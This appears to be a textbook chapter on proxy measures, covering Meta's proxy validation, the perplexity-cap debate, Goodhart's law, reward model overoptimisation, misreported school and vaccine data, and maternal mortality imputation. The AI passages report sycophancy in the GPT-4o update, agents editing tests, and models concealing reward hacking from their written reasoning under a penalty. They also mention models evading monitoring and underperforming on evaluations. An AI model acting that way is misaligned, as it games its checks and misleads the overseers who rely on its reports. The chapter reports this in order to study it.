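Meta has built software to test for this difference, among others. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe in *proxymate* how it compares a proxy with the outcome it stands for, using cases where both are known. The software checks whether those cases resemble the whole population, whether the proxy is right in individual cases, whether it gives the right overall answer, and whether the relationship between proxy and outcome holds across settings. Meta altered the published figures to protect confidential data but kept their relative sizes.

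A team at Meta wanted to know how product changes affected revenue after deducting unpaid bills. The true figure takes more than 60 days to arrive, so the team built a model to predict it immediately and used the prediction as a proxy. Individual predictions were imprecise, but across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the effects estimated from the proxy explained 82 per cent of the variation in the true effects and had the same sign in 23 comparisons. When the software predicted each comparison from the others, the typical error was 0.84, about twice the typical standard error of 0.41. The team decided to trust the proxy on whether a change helped or hurt, and to wait for the real figure when it needed to know the size of the effect.

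That seems a sensible compromise, but the proxy and the true outcome can still differ in sign. The team now uses the proxy in about 300 experiments a year, so if the signs keep differing in 4 cases out of 27, they will differ in about 44 experiments a year. Some of these differences will come from noise in the true outcome, and not all of the rest will lead to a bad decision.

A proxy can agree strongly with experts on the cases they reviewed and still perform poorly on the rest. Darmon and colleagues, another team at Meta, tried to estimate how many accounts on a messaging platform were running scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, and the team compared three cheaper proxies with their verdicts. One proxy agreed strongly with the experts, but the reviewed accounts came from a review queue full of ones that someone had already flagged. When the team reweighted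 the sample to resemble the whole platform, the share of scam accounts estimated from the experts' verdicts fell from 31.9 to 3.0 per cent. On the reweighted sample, the proxy that had agreed strongly with the experts caught only 17.3 per cent of scams, and the other two caught about 30 per cent. The team rejected all three. The 3.0 per cent estimate is itself uncertain because it depends heavily on a few accounts with very large weights.

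A proxy must also stay reliable across times and places, which a single good validation cannot establish. Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Another sepsis tool did work in a new location, so such failures aren't inherent in predicting sepsis. Darmon and colleagues consider their own checks of stability unreliable with fewer than five past settings, but many governments that use a proxy means test have only one old survey.

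The proxy should also respond to the programme's effects. A proxy means test can be quite good at choosing whom to pay but useless for showing whether the payments worked. A family that spends its cash on food becomes less poor, but its score stays the same because the test looks at its walls, its size and the parents' schooling, which haven't changed. Phone records have the opposite problem, because Novissi's mobile payments could have changed how recipients used their phones without changing how well they lived. To find out whether the money helped, an official has to measure consumption, at least in a sample.

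Resistance to gaming matters when someone gains from a particular result. Households can hide a television, and companies can game benchmarks. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. Anyone choosing a proxy should at least ask who would gain from distorting it and how much effort or money that would take.

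People use a proxy because it costs less, but they tend to underestimate its cost. The budget has to cover measuring both the proxy and the real outcome in some cases, and doing so again when conditions change. Darmon and colleagues found that the data often sat in separate systems that someone had to connect. Several teams at Meta also passed over the statistically best proxy for one that fitted their existing software. That is fine if the chosen proxy is only slightly worse and the team knows by how much.

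### Should perplexity limit AI?

Since November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have been debating a proxy in public. The quantity they would like to limit is, roughly, how capable an AI system is. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Nobody has an agreed measure of that. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text that it has not seen. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

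$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and behaving well.

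In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a vast amount of text. If so, the thing to measure is how well a model predicts text. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

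The proposal has several strengths. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and has no maximum score for models to reach, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, grants that it has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also captures gains that a limit on computing power would miss, since more efficient training produces a better model on the same machines. It has already been informative. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, measured on its own unpublished code, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from them that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

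Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but he sees three drawbacks in it as the basis for a limit. The most damaging is that it ignores reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports the figures he used, which come from a combined score of capability:

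| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Such a rule has to decide about one model at a time, so it fails when loss ranks individual models in the wrong order, as it does here.

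The relationship between perplexity and intelligence has also been unstable over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later stages of training, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception. Anyone tracking only perplexity would have concluded that the models had barely improved.

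*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress, based on 19 open-weight reasoning models. Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's capability score from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). A cap might therefore at most halve the pace of progress.

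Ivanov rightly doubts that this would carry over to the leading companies under an actual cap. The 52 per cent figure comes from years when developers could improve both stages of training. If one stage were capped, they would put more money and people into the other. This is Kaplan's third objection, and he thinks reinforcement learning carries the greater risk of producing misaligned models. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. A cap could therefore both slow AI down and make it less safe.

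Kaplan's remaining objection is that a company could game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a contrived but clear example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that, but they might struggle with a company that switched to a different training objective or an odd way of splitting text into tokens, since it could have honest reasons for doing so. Perplexity figures have been fairly trustworthy until now because developers have wanted them to be low, but under a limit some developers would want them to look high.

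Other complaints about the measure seem weaker. OpenAI tested its models on code, and critics suspected that recent models did well only because their training had included more code. Ivanov got much the same result with code, web pages and miscellaneous text, although he did not have OpenAI's models to test. Pachocki himself acknowledges that scores from different companies are hard to compare, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared set of test texts.

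They would still welcome a limit, because a slower pace would allow more time and developers could amend a flawed standard later. They would also cap research into better training methods, because their larger worry is that companies would keep discovering these methods without using them, and could then advance rapidly if the limit were lifted or broken.

The two companies' positions overlap. Pachocki wrote of perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss but also track how capable a model is after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan's figures make a strong case against using perplexity alone, but not against using it as one of several tripwires, any of which would make a developer stop and investigate.

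His additions are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure. An overall capability score has to be built from benchmarks, which have all the problems that Bean and colleagues found. A test of how well a model can evade monitoring works only if the model performs to its full ability when tested.

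## What optimisation does to a proxy

A proxy can closely match the quantity it stands for over many years, then stop doing so once people or a training algorithm start to optimise it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

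Strathern's version is catchier but too strong, because some measures stay useful long after they become targets. Whether a proxy stays useful depends a lot on why it was related to the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break that relationship.

**Regressional** effects come from ordinary error, so they affect every proxy that has any. If a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, anyone who picks the most extreme scores also picks large errors. In Togo, the proxy means test had a correlation of about 0.69 with consumption. If both follow a bell curve, households that score two standard deviations below the average on the test are, on average, only about 1.4 below it in consumption, so they are less poor than they look. Similarly, if a developer samples 100 replies and keeps the one that a reward model scores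 highest, that reply is probably good but probably also overrated.

**Extremal** effects appear when optimisation reaches conditions in which nobody has checked the relationship between the proxy and the target. Richer districts are generally brighter at night, but some of the brightest spots on a satellite image are gas flares at oil fields, so a ministry that looked for its richest districts by picking the brightest might pick ones with gas flares instead. Similarly, raters may prefer a 300-word answer to a 50-word one, and a reward model trained on such comparisons may score 3,000 words of padding even higher.

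In **causal** effects, somebody changes the proxy by means that don't depend on the goal. Children in homes with many books tend to read well, partly because parents who read buy books. If a ministry posts ten books to every home, children's reading will improve less than the increase in books would suggest. Similarly, if an AI developer rewards citations because accurate answers tend to include them, the model may learn to attach citations to inaccurate answers.

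**Adversarial** effects require another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a coding agent rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can edit the tests.

Several of these problems can happen at once, but it helps to tell them apart because they need different fixes. For example, more survey data would improve the poverty formula but wouldn't stop people from breeding cobras to collect the bounty.

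### Why the largest errors matter most

Regressional error sounds like the mildest of the four, since the chosen cases are merely less good than they appear. Whether it stays mild depends on how big the biggest errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with a very simple model:

$$M=G+\xi$$

$G$ is the true value of the goal, $M$ is the measured score and $\xi$ is the error, which in most of the results is independent of $G$. Suppose someone has a large set of candidates, such as policies or versions of an AI system, and keeps only those with the highest scores. The question is what happens to $G$ as the selection becomes stricter.

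The effect of optimising a proxy depends on the tail of its error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. An error ten times the usual size almost never occurs if errors follow a bell curve. Under a power law, the density of errors of size $x$ falls only as $x^{-\beta}$, so enormous errors are uncommon, but a search over many candidates will find them.

| Goal | Error | Result of ever stricter selection |
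|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The goal keeps rising, though by less than the score |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises and then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Among the top candidates, score and goal agree almost perfectly |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Among the top candidates, a higher score goes with a lower goal |

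El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it weak Goodhart when further optimisation is useless, and strong Goodhart when it does harm.

It seems odd that stricter selection on a score with a positive correlation to the goal could make things worse. Suppose every candidate has a goal value between 0 and 1, and the selector keeps those that score at least $m$, a high bar. A candidate of true value $g$ clears the bar only with an error of at least $m-g$. For a power law, the expected score of those that do clear it is

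$$\mathbb{E}[M\mid M\ge m,\,G=g]=m+\frac{m-g}{\beta-2}$$

The expected score falls as $g$ rises. Worse candidates need larger errors to pass the threshold, and if the errors follow a power law, they also tend to exceed it by more. When the selector raises the threshold again, the worse candidates are more likely to stay above it. Eventually the threshold is so high that a difference between 0 and 1 hardly matters, and the selected candidates are no better on average than a random draw.

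In that example the optimiser only loses its gains. The result can be disastrous only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has its thickest tail where the goal is worst. Selecting for higher scores then lowers the expected value of the goal without limit. Two proxies with the same average error, error variance and correlation with the goal can therefore lead to very different outcomes under strong optimisation.

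They also offer a rule of thumb. With thick-tailed error, trouble can start once the selector keeps a smaller share of candidates than

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and goal over all candidates. A correlation of 0.9 permits picking roughly the top half, and 0.99 permits the top 14 per cent. To pick the top 1 per cent safely, the selector would need a correlation of 0.99995, which no poverty formula or reward model comes near.

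This rule is more pessimistic than the theorems behind it justify. It comes from cases where the goal is bounded and the error is not. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, where the goal and the error both had power-law tails and the error's tail was thicker, the reversal appeared only when selection reached about one candidate in four million. When both follow bell curves, there is no reversal. But a developer seldom knows which case applies. A few hundred validated cases give a decent estimate of the correlation, but they provide very little information about errors that occur once in a million.

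In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations, a recommender system chooses content for a user, and its designers underestimate how much the user's tastes will shift towards what the user has already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction, which was higher than the Togo formula's correlation. The version that scored best on the measure got 61,099 on it but only 986 for real satisfaction, while the best version available would have got 56,539 for real satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang rightly don't regard a toy model as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that designers can choose one of the worst candidates even when their measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the real goal over ordinary candidates.

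### A budget with an uncounted good

A proxy can also be perfectly accurate and still mislead because it leaves something out. Suppose a health ministry gives a clinic a budget of 100. The ministry counts vaccinations. It does not count the treatment of sick children, which parents value just as much. Both have diminishing returns, so let the value of each be the square root of what the clinic spends on it:

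$$V=\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{100-x}$$

where $x$ is spending on vaccinations. The ministry sees only $\sqrt{x}$ and presses the clinic to raise it.

| Spending on vaccinations / treatment | What the ministry sees | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 / 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 / 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 95 / 5 | 9.7 | 12.0 |
| 100 / 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The ministry's figure improves in every row. The pressure helps at first, because the clinic was spending too little on vaccinations. Past 50/50 it does harm, and past 80/20 the children are worse off than before the ministry got involved. The damage also speeds up, and the last five units of budget raise the ministry's figure by about 0.25 while lowering the true value by 2.

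Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. Their assumptions are:

- People value $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any one is better.
- Every attribute uses up limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- The proxy rewards only some of the attributes and never changes.
- The system goes on optimising until it has raised the proxy as far as it can go.

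So if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level, as treatment did at 100/0. That level isn't always terrible, so the stronger result needs two more conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than any chosen standard, which diminishing returns and rising costs will usually ensure. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. True value then ends below any level one picks, however the system optimises.

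The theorem allows unlimited loss only where an omitted good can get worse without limit, though people often cite it as if any omission led to catastrophe. In the clinic, spending on treatment can't go below zero, so value can't go below 10, and the loss is bad but limited. Real systems also stop well short of complete optimisation. The order of events, with a gain first and a loss later, still seems to carry over. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Whichever two of the four the designers put into the proxy, total value rose for a while and then ended below where it had started.

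### Reward models under pressure

AI researchers have seen this rise and fall in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how human approval changes as a developer optimises a language model harder against a reward model. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

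The proxy score kept going up. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fitted the curves. Let $d$ be the distance between the optimised model and the original one (the square root of a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). When the developer picks the best of $n$ sampled replies, the gold score's gain is about

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

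and with reinforcement learning it is about

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. In the first formula the peak is at $a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. In the second, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Larger reward models and more labels gave better curves, with less overoptimisation.

These models were small by today's standards, and the gold model was only another model, without the habits of real raters. Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found the same deterioration in newer methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It sometimes began before the model had finished its first pass through the training data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et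 al., 2023) tested averaging several reward models so that their errors would cancel. This helped but didn't solve the problem, because the reward models shared some errors.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested open reward models and found scores consistent with light-tailed error, which does less damage than heavy-tailed error. The paper warns that error in future sources of reward may not be light-tailed. The error in a reward model's score for a paragraph may be limited, but an agent that earns reward for profit or for passing tests could find a loophole worth a thousand times the usual amount.

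The best-known case outside the laboratory is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after the rollout finished. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

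This looks like the case of the clinic's budget, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in place of vaccinations. Users like agreeable replies, and up to a point agreeableness is part of a good reply, but the ratings don't measure whether the advice was sound. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

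Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That was unsurprising, since the trial measured much the same thing as the clicks. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have quantified their concern. It launched the model based on the test and trial results, and later called that the wrong decision.

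### When the party being judged supplies the figures

In the clinic example, the vaccination figure was accurate, but the clinic neglected everything else. A different failure occurs when the clinic reports its own figure and is paid according to it, because it can then raise the figure without vaccinating anyone. Adding more indicators would help with the neglected treatment, but a dishonest clinic could falsify those too.

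Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, studied data from African schools and clinics. Governments get enrolment figures from schools, which become administrative data, and from household surveys that ask parents whether their children go to school. Schools may benefit from reporting more pupils, but parents gain nothing by overstating attendance. The study compared the two sources across 46 surveys in 21 African countries. According to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, the average rise in enrolment was 3.1 percentage points, or about a third, larger in the administrative data than in the surveys. Sandefur and Glassman found no such bias outside Africa.

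A gap alone might mean only that the two methods differ, so timing is the more important evidence. Several countries abolished school fees and began to pay schools a grant for each pupil instead. Schools that had previously gained little from the government by exaggerating their numbers could now get more money by doing so. Sandefur and Glassman compared changes in the gap in countries that made the switch with changes elsewhere. The gap was 2.4 points before countries abolished fees, and it grew by roughly 10 more afterwards. In Kenya, the administrative figures jumped when the government abolished fees in 2003, but the Center for Global Development reports that a survey by the national statistics bureau and the Demographic and Health Survey both showed enrolment completely flat.

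The Kenyan government was probably deceived too. Sandefur and Glassman use enrolment as an example of schools misleading their own government, and vaccination as an example of governments misleading donors. In 2000 Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, offered governments a fixed payment for each additional child vaccinated against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, and relied on the governments' own reports to count them. Sandefur and Glassman estimate that this inflated reported coverage by 5 per cent across 41 African countries. An earlier study had put the possible overpayment at US$140 million.

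A commentary from the Center for Global Development on that earlier study objects that surveys of mothers had always given lower coverage than clinics' reports, so a gap doesn't prove corruption. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the gap should widen when payments begin. It is harder to rule out that countries changed their record-keeping at the same time as their funding. A ministry that starts to pay per pupil has to set up better registers, which might include pupils the old ones had missed. But then those pupils should have appeared in the surveys all along, and in Kenya they did not.

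Misreporting also doesn't prove that the money achieved nothing. *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) compared countries just above and just below the income limit for Gavi's aid. It found no rise in coverage for cheap vaccines that countries already used, but large effects for some newer, more expensive ones, although the statistical significance of those effects was shaky. The method also provides little evidence about the poorest countries, which are far from the limit. Evaluators have to be careful about where their coverage figures come from. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon, 2019) studied 51 recipient countries using estimates from the World Health Organization and UNICEF, which draw partly on the administrative reports in question.

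Governments have even more at stake in economic growth, and outsiders can't survey it by knocking on doors. Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite pictures of light at night as the independent check. Economic activity produces light, and a finance minister cannot edit the pictures. Martínez took 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 and fitted an equation of this form:

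$$\ln \text{GDP}_{it}=\mu_i+\delta_t+(\phi_0+\phi_1 A_{it})\ln L_{it}+\dots$$

$L_{it}$ is the light from country $i$ in year $t$, and $A_{it}$ is a score for how authoritarian the country is. $\mu_i$ and $\delta_t$ remove permanent differences between countries and anything that affected all of them in a given year. If all countries report honestly and light tracks output equally well everywhere, $\phi_1$ should be zero. Martínez found that it was positive, meaning that autocracies reported more growth for the same increase in light. He estimates that they exaggerate their yearly growth by as much as 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent could be reported as 2.7 per cent.

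Martínez's result held when he checked many differences between countries that might change how light tracks output. For example, an authoritarian state might build steelworks and barracks where a democracy would have lit up shops and homes. His more persuasive evidence is that the discrepancy grows when a government has more reason to exaggerate or faces weaker constraints, and that it is found in the parts of GDP that governments compile themselves and outsiders can hardly verify, such as investment and public spending. Differences in what countries build would not explain that pattern. Still, the 35 per cent is an estimate for a type of regime and doesn't show that any particular country exaggerated. A government that knew creditors were watching the lights could also distort the check by putting up more street lamps.

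In AI systems, anything a model writes about itself is the equivalent of a school's enrolment return. Many current models reason in text before they answer, and developers read that text to check whether the model is solving a task or cheating on it. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a cheat, training acts on the text they are using as a check. To see what happens when training acts on the written reasoning, Google analysed a small run that it had not used for any production model. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not disclose rose from 11.2 per cent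 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of them, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. Those it did mention fell from 89 to about 80, a drop of about 10 per cent, compared with the 61 per cent fall in vocabulary. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have reported a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

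In a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, though it comes from one small run and Google had to infer the hacks from features of the solutions. Models may also stop mentioning hacking without being directly punished for it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models that learned to exploit their reward across a range of settings. When the researchers added a commonly used penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the model kept hacking, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

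The comparison with schools is limited because a head teacher who pads the register knows the real number. We can explain the Gemini run without assuming any such knowledge or intention, because training made whatever escaped the penalty more common. That makes the problem harder to deter, since the threat of an audit has no effect on a training process. However, developers can rerun the training without the penalty and compare the results, which is not possible for Kenya's schools.

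### Proxies that survive

However, people constantly target proxies, and many of those proxies remain reliable. Developers have spent enormous sums on lowering perplexity, and the resulting models were more capable. Enrolment figures outside Africa showed no sign of the bias that Sandefur and Glassman found in Africa, although officials there presumably also have an incentive to report good news.

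In theory, too, a proxy can survive optimisation under some conditions. One is thin-tailed error. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, for example, more optimisation always helps a little. Another is that the proxy rewards the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small increases in such a proxy always raise true value, provided the system wastes nothing. The clinic met this condition between 20/80 and 50/50. They also show that overoptimisation disappears if the system can keep the attributes the proxy leaves out exactly as they were, but nobody knows how to guarantee this when the list of those attributes is long and partly unknown.

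A proxy's reliability also depends on who controls the data behind it. Perplexity worked well as a proxy partly because a model can't rewrite the text it has to predict. Martínez's discrepancy was smaller where governments faced stronger constraints. Independent surveys provide a similar check on school registers, as long as someone pays for them.

Recent evidence also suggests that developers can reduce a measured fault without obvious harm. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This could well be a real improvement, but models that had learned to cheat only in ways the testers missed would produce the same finding. It would be rash to dismiss that possibility after the Gemini result.

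Optimising a proxy usually helps at first and may later hurt. A manager who could see the true value would stop optimising when it peaked. Gao and colleagues could see where the gold score peaked because they had built the gold model. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that most known cases of reward hacking in leading systems were discovered only after the fact, where controlled study is impractical. They rebuilt an older set of small game worlds as text tasks for language models, so that researchers can study reward hacking in settings where the designer's intent is known.

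When nobody can measure an objective well, the turning point is hard to see even for someone looking for it. The proxy rises on both sides of the peak, so it can't be used to locate it, and the curve of true value is flat near the top. If the clinic moves from 50/50 to 64/36, true value falls from 14.1 to 14, a loss of 1 per cent, and at 80/20 the loss is still only about 5 per cent. A household survey with a respectable 5 per cent margin of error could easily fail to distinguish the best budget from one that has undone all the good the ministry did. By the time the drop is large enough to show up clearly, the clinic is on the steep part of the curve, where further shifts reduce true value much faster.

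The problem is worse when optimisation is fast. A ministry that presses its clinics for a year and then runs a survey will have the results before the next budget. A training run can pass the peak in an afternoon, while evidence about someone's long-term wellbeing takes years to arrive. OpenAI discovered the problem with GPT-4o within days because flattery is easy to recognise in a model's replies. If the update had instead made people slightly worse at running their own lives, the clicks would have looked just as good, and nobody would have had a reason to withdraw it.

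## Imputing missing values

Comparing a proxy with direct measurements is the surest way to notice that it has gone wrong, but those measurements usually have gaps. Interviewers can't reach some districts, and nobody reads most of what an AI system writes. People who need complete figures impute the missing values from other data. How much to trust the imputed values depends mostly on why the real ones are missing.

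### Three reasons for a gap

Suppose the government with cash to hand out runs a new survey. The country has 200 districts, but interviewers reach only 50 because of an armed conflict. Statisticians sort missing data into three kinds, using terms that go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin.

The values are *missing completely at random* if a district's chance of being surveyed has nothing to do with its poverty or anything else about it. That would be true if officials could afford to survey only 50 districts and chose them by lottery. The average of the surveyed districts would then be a fair estimate for the others.

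Values are, confusingly, called *missing at random* if the chance that a district was surveyed depends only on recorded information. For example, interviewers may have skipped most of the districts with heavy fighting, but a monitoring group has counted the clashes in every district. If the violent districts the interviewers reached are no richer or poorer than the violent districts they missed, a statistician can use data from the first group to estimate the missing values in the second.

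The values are *not missing at random* if a district's chance of being surveyed depends on its poverty, even among districts with the same recorded violence. For example, an armed group may have closed the roads to the districts where people were going hungry.

Officials can't tell from the survey which of the last two cases applies, because the cases differ only in values that nobody has. They have to argue from what they know about the fieldwork, or go back and measure some of the missing districts. They also need surveyed districts of every kind. If interviewers reached no violent districts, the statistician has no comparable districts from which to impute the missing values, however good the records of the fighting are.

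### Counting mothers' deaths without death records

The maternal mortality ratio is the number of women who die from causes related to pregnancy or childbirth for every 100,000 live births. A country can count these deaths properly only if it registers deaths and their causes, and in 2020 more than two thirds of low-income countries had no standard system for reporting causes of death. *Trends in maternal mortality estimates 2000 to 2023* (2025), from the World Health Organization and four other international bodies, still gives a figure for each of 195 countries and territories in every year.

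Estimates of maternal mortality start from 5,727 country-years of data going back to 1985. Just over half come from death registration and about a fifth from household surveys, which often ask people whether a sister died during or soon after a pregnancy. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 70 per cent of the world's maternal deaths but supplied only 92 of the 3,083 country-years of registration data. For the pandemic years 2020 to 2022, only 90 of the 195 countries had any usable data, and nine of those were in sub-Saharan Africa.

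The modellers then correct the registration data, since doctors and clerks often record a maternal death as something else. *Estimating misclassification errors in the reporting of maternal mortality* (Peterson, Chou and colleagues, 2022) introduced a model for this because only some countries have checked their records, and only for some periods. The latest version estimates that registration systems correctly identify 71.4 per cent of maternal deaths (uncertainty interval 22 to 97), so a typical count has to rise by about 40 per cent. Countries that have never checked their own records get this global correction, although none of the checks behind it come from sub-Saharan Africa and well over half come from Europe and North America.

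Next, a regression predicts what share of deaths among women aged 15 to 49 are maternal. It has three predictors: income per person, the birth rate, and the share of births attended by skilled staff. Apart from deaths linked to HIV and COVID-19, which the modellers add separately, the estimate for a country in year $t$ is

$$\text{MMR}_t = E_t \times D_t$$

where $E_t$ is the ratio that the regression implies and $D_t$ is a multiplier that pulls it towards the country's own data. An earlier UN model had no such multiplier, and *A Bayesian approach to the global estimation of maternal mortality* (2015) points out that its estimates did not necessarily follow the trend in a country's data. Where a country has no data, $D_t$ stays near 1 and the three predictors determine the trend. Even the number of women who die from all causes is often a modelled estimate, because for 117 of the 237 countries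 and areas that the UN covers, the data on death rates by age were too sparse or too poor.

The resulting 80 per cent intervals are wide. The global ratio for 2023 is 197 (174 to 234), Nigeria's is 993 (718 to 1,540), and Somalia's is 563 (244 to 1,089). Even if the model is right, about one true value in five lies outside its interval.

The global interval is relatively narrow partly because errors about single countries tend to cancel, but errors in assumptions shared across countries don't. For instance, the modellers raise every survey or census figure by 10 per cent to allow for deaths early in pregnancy that these sources may miss. If the right adjustment is 20 per cent, all those figures are too low.

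An interval also gives little indication of whether the model is right. *Simulation-based estimates and projections of global, regional and country-level maternal mortality* compares three models and finds that their estimates differ substantially for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Afghanistan. The disagreement over Nigeria matters a great deal because the country accounts for more than a quarter of the UN's global total of maternal deaths. Dorrington and Bradshaw (2015), in *Acknowledging uncertainty about maternal mortality estimates*, made a similar complaint about South Africa, where rival estimates varied widely and tended to understate their uncertainty.

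The series is still well worth having, because without it there would be no figures for many of the places where most of these women die. But it is unsuitable for some purposes, because in a country without data the published ratio falls whenever recorded income or skilled attendance rises, whether or not fewer women die. A researcher who used those figures to show that skilled attendance saves lives would partly be rediscovering the modellers' assumption. The UN's child mortality series has some of the same features. According to *Humility is critical in science communication*, its model uses information from other countries and extends each country's curve to a common year, and the extension gets longer when surveys stop.

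### A month without prices

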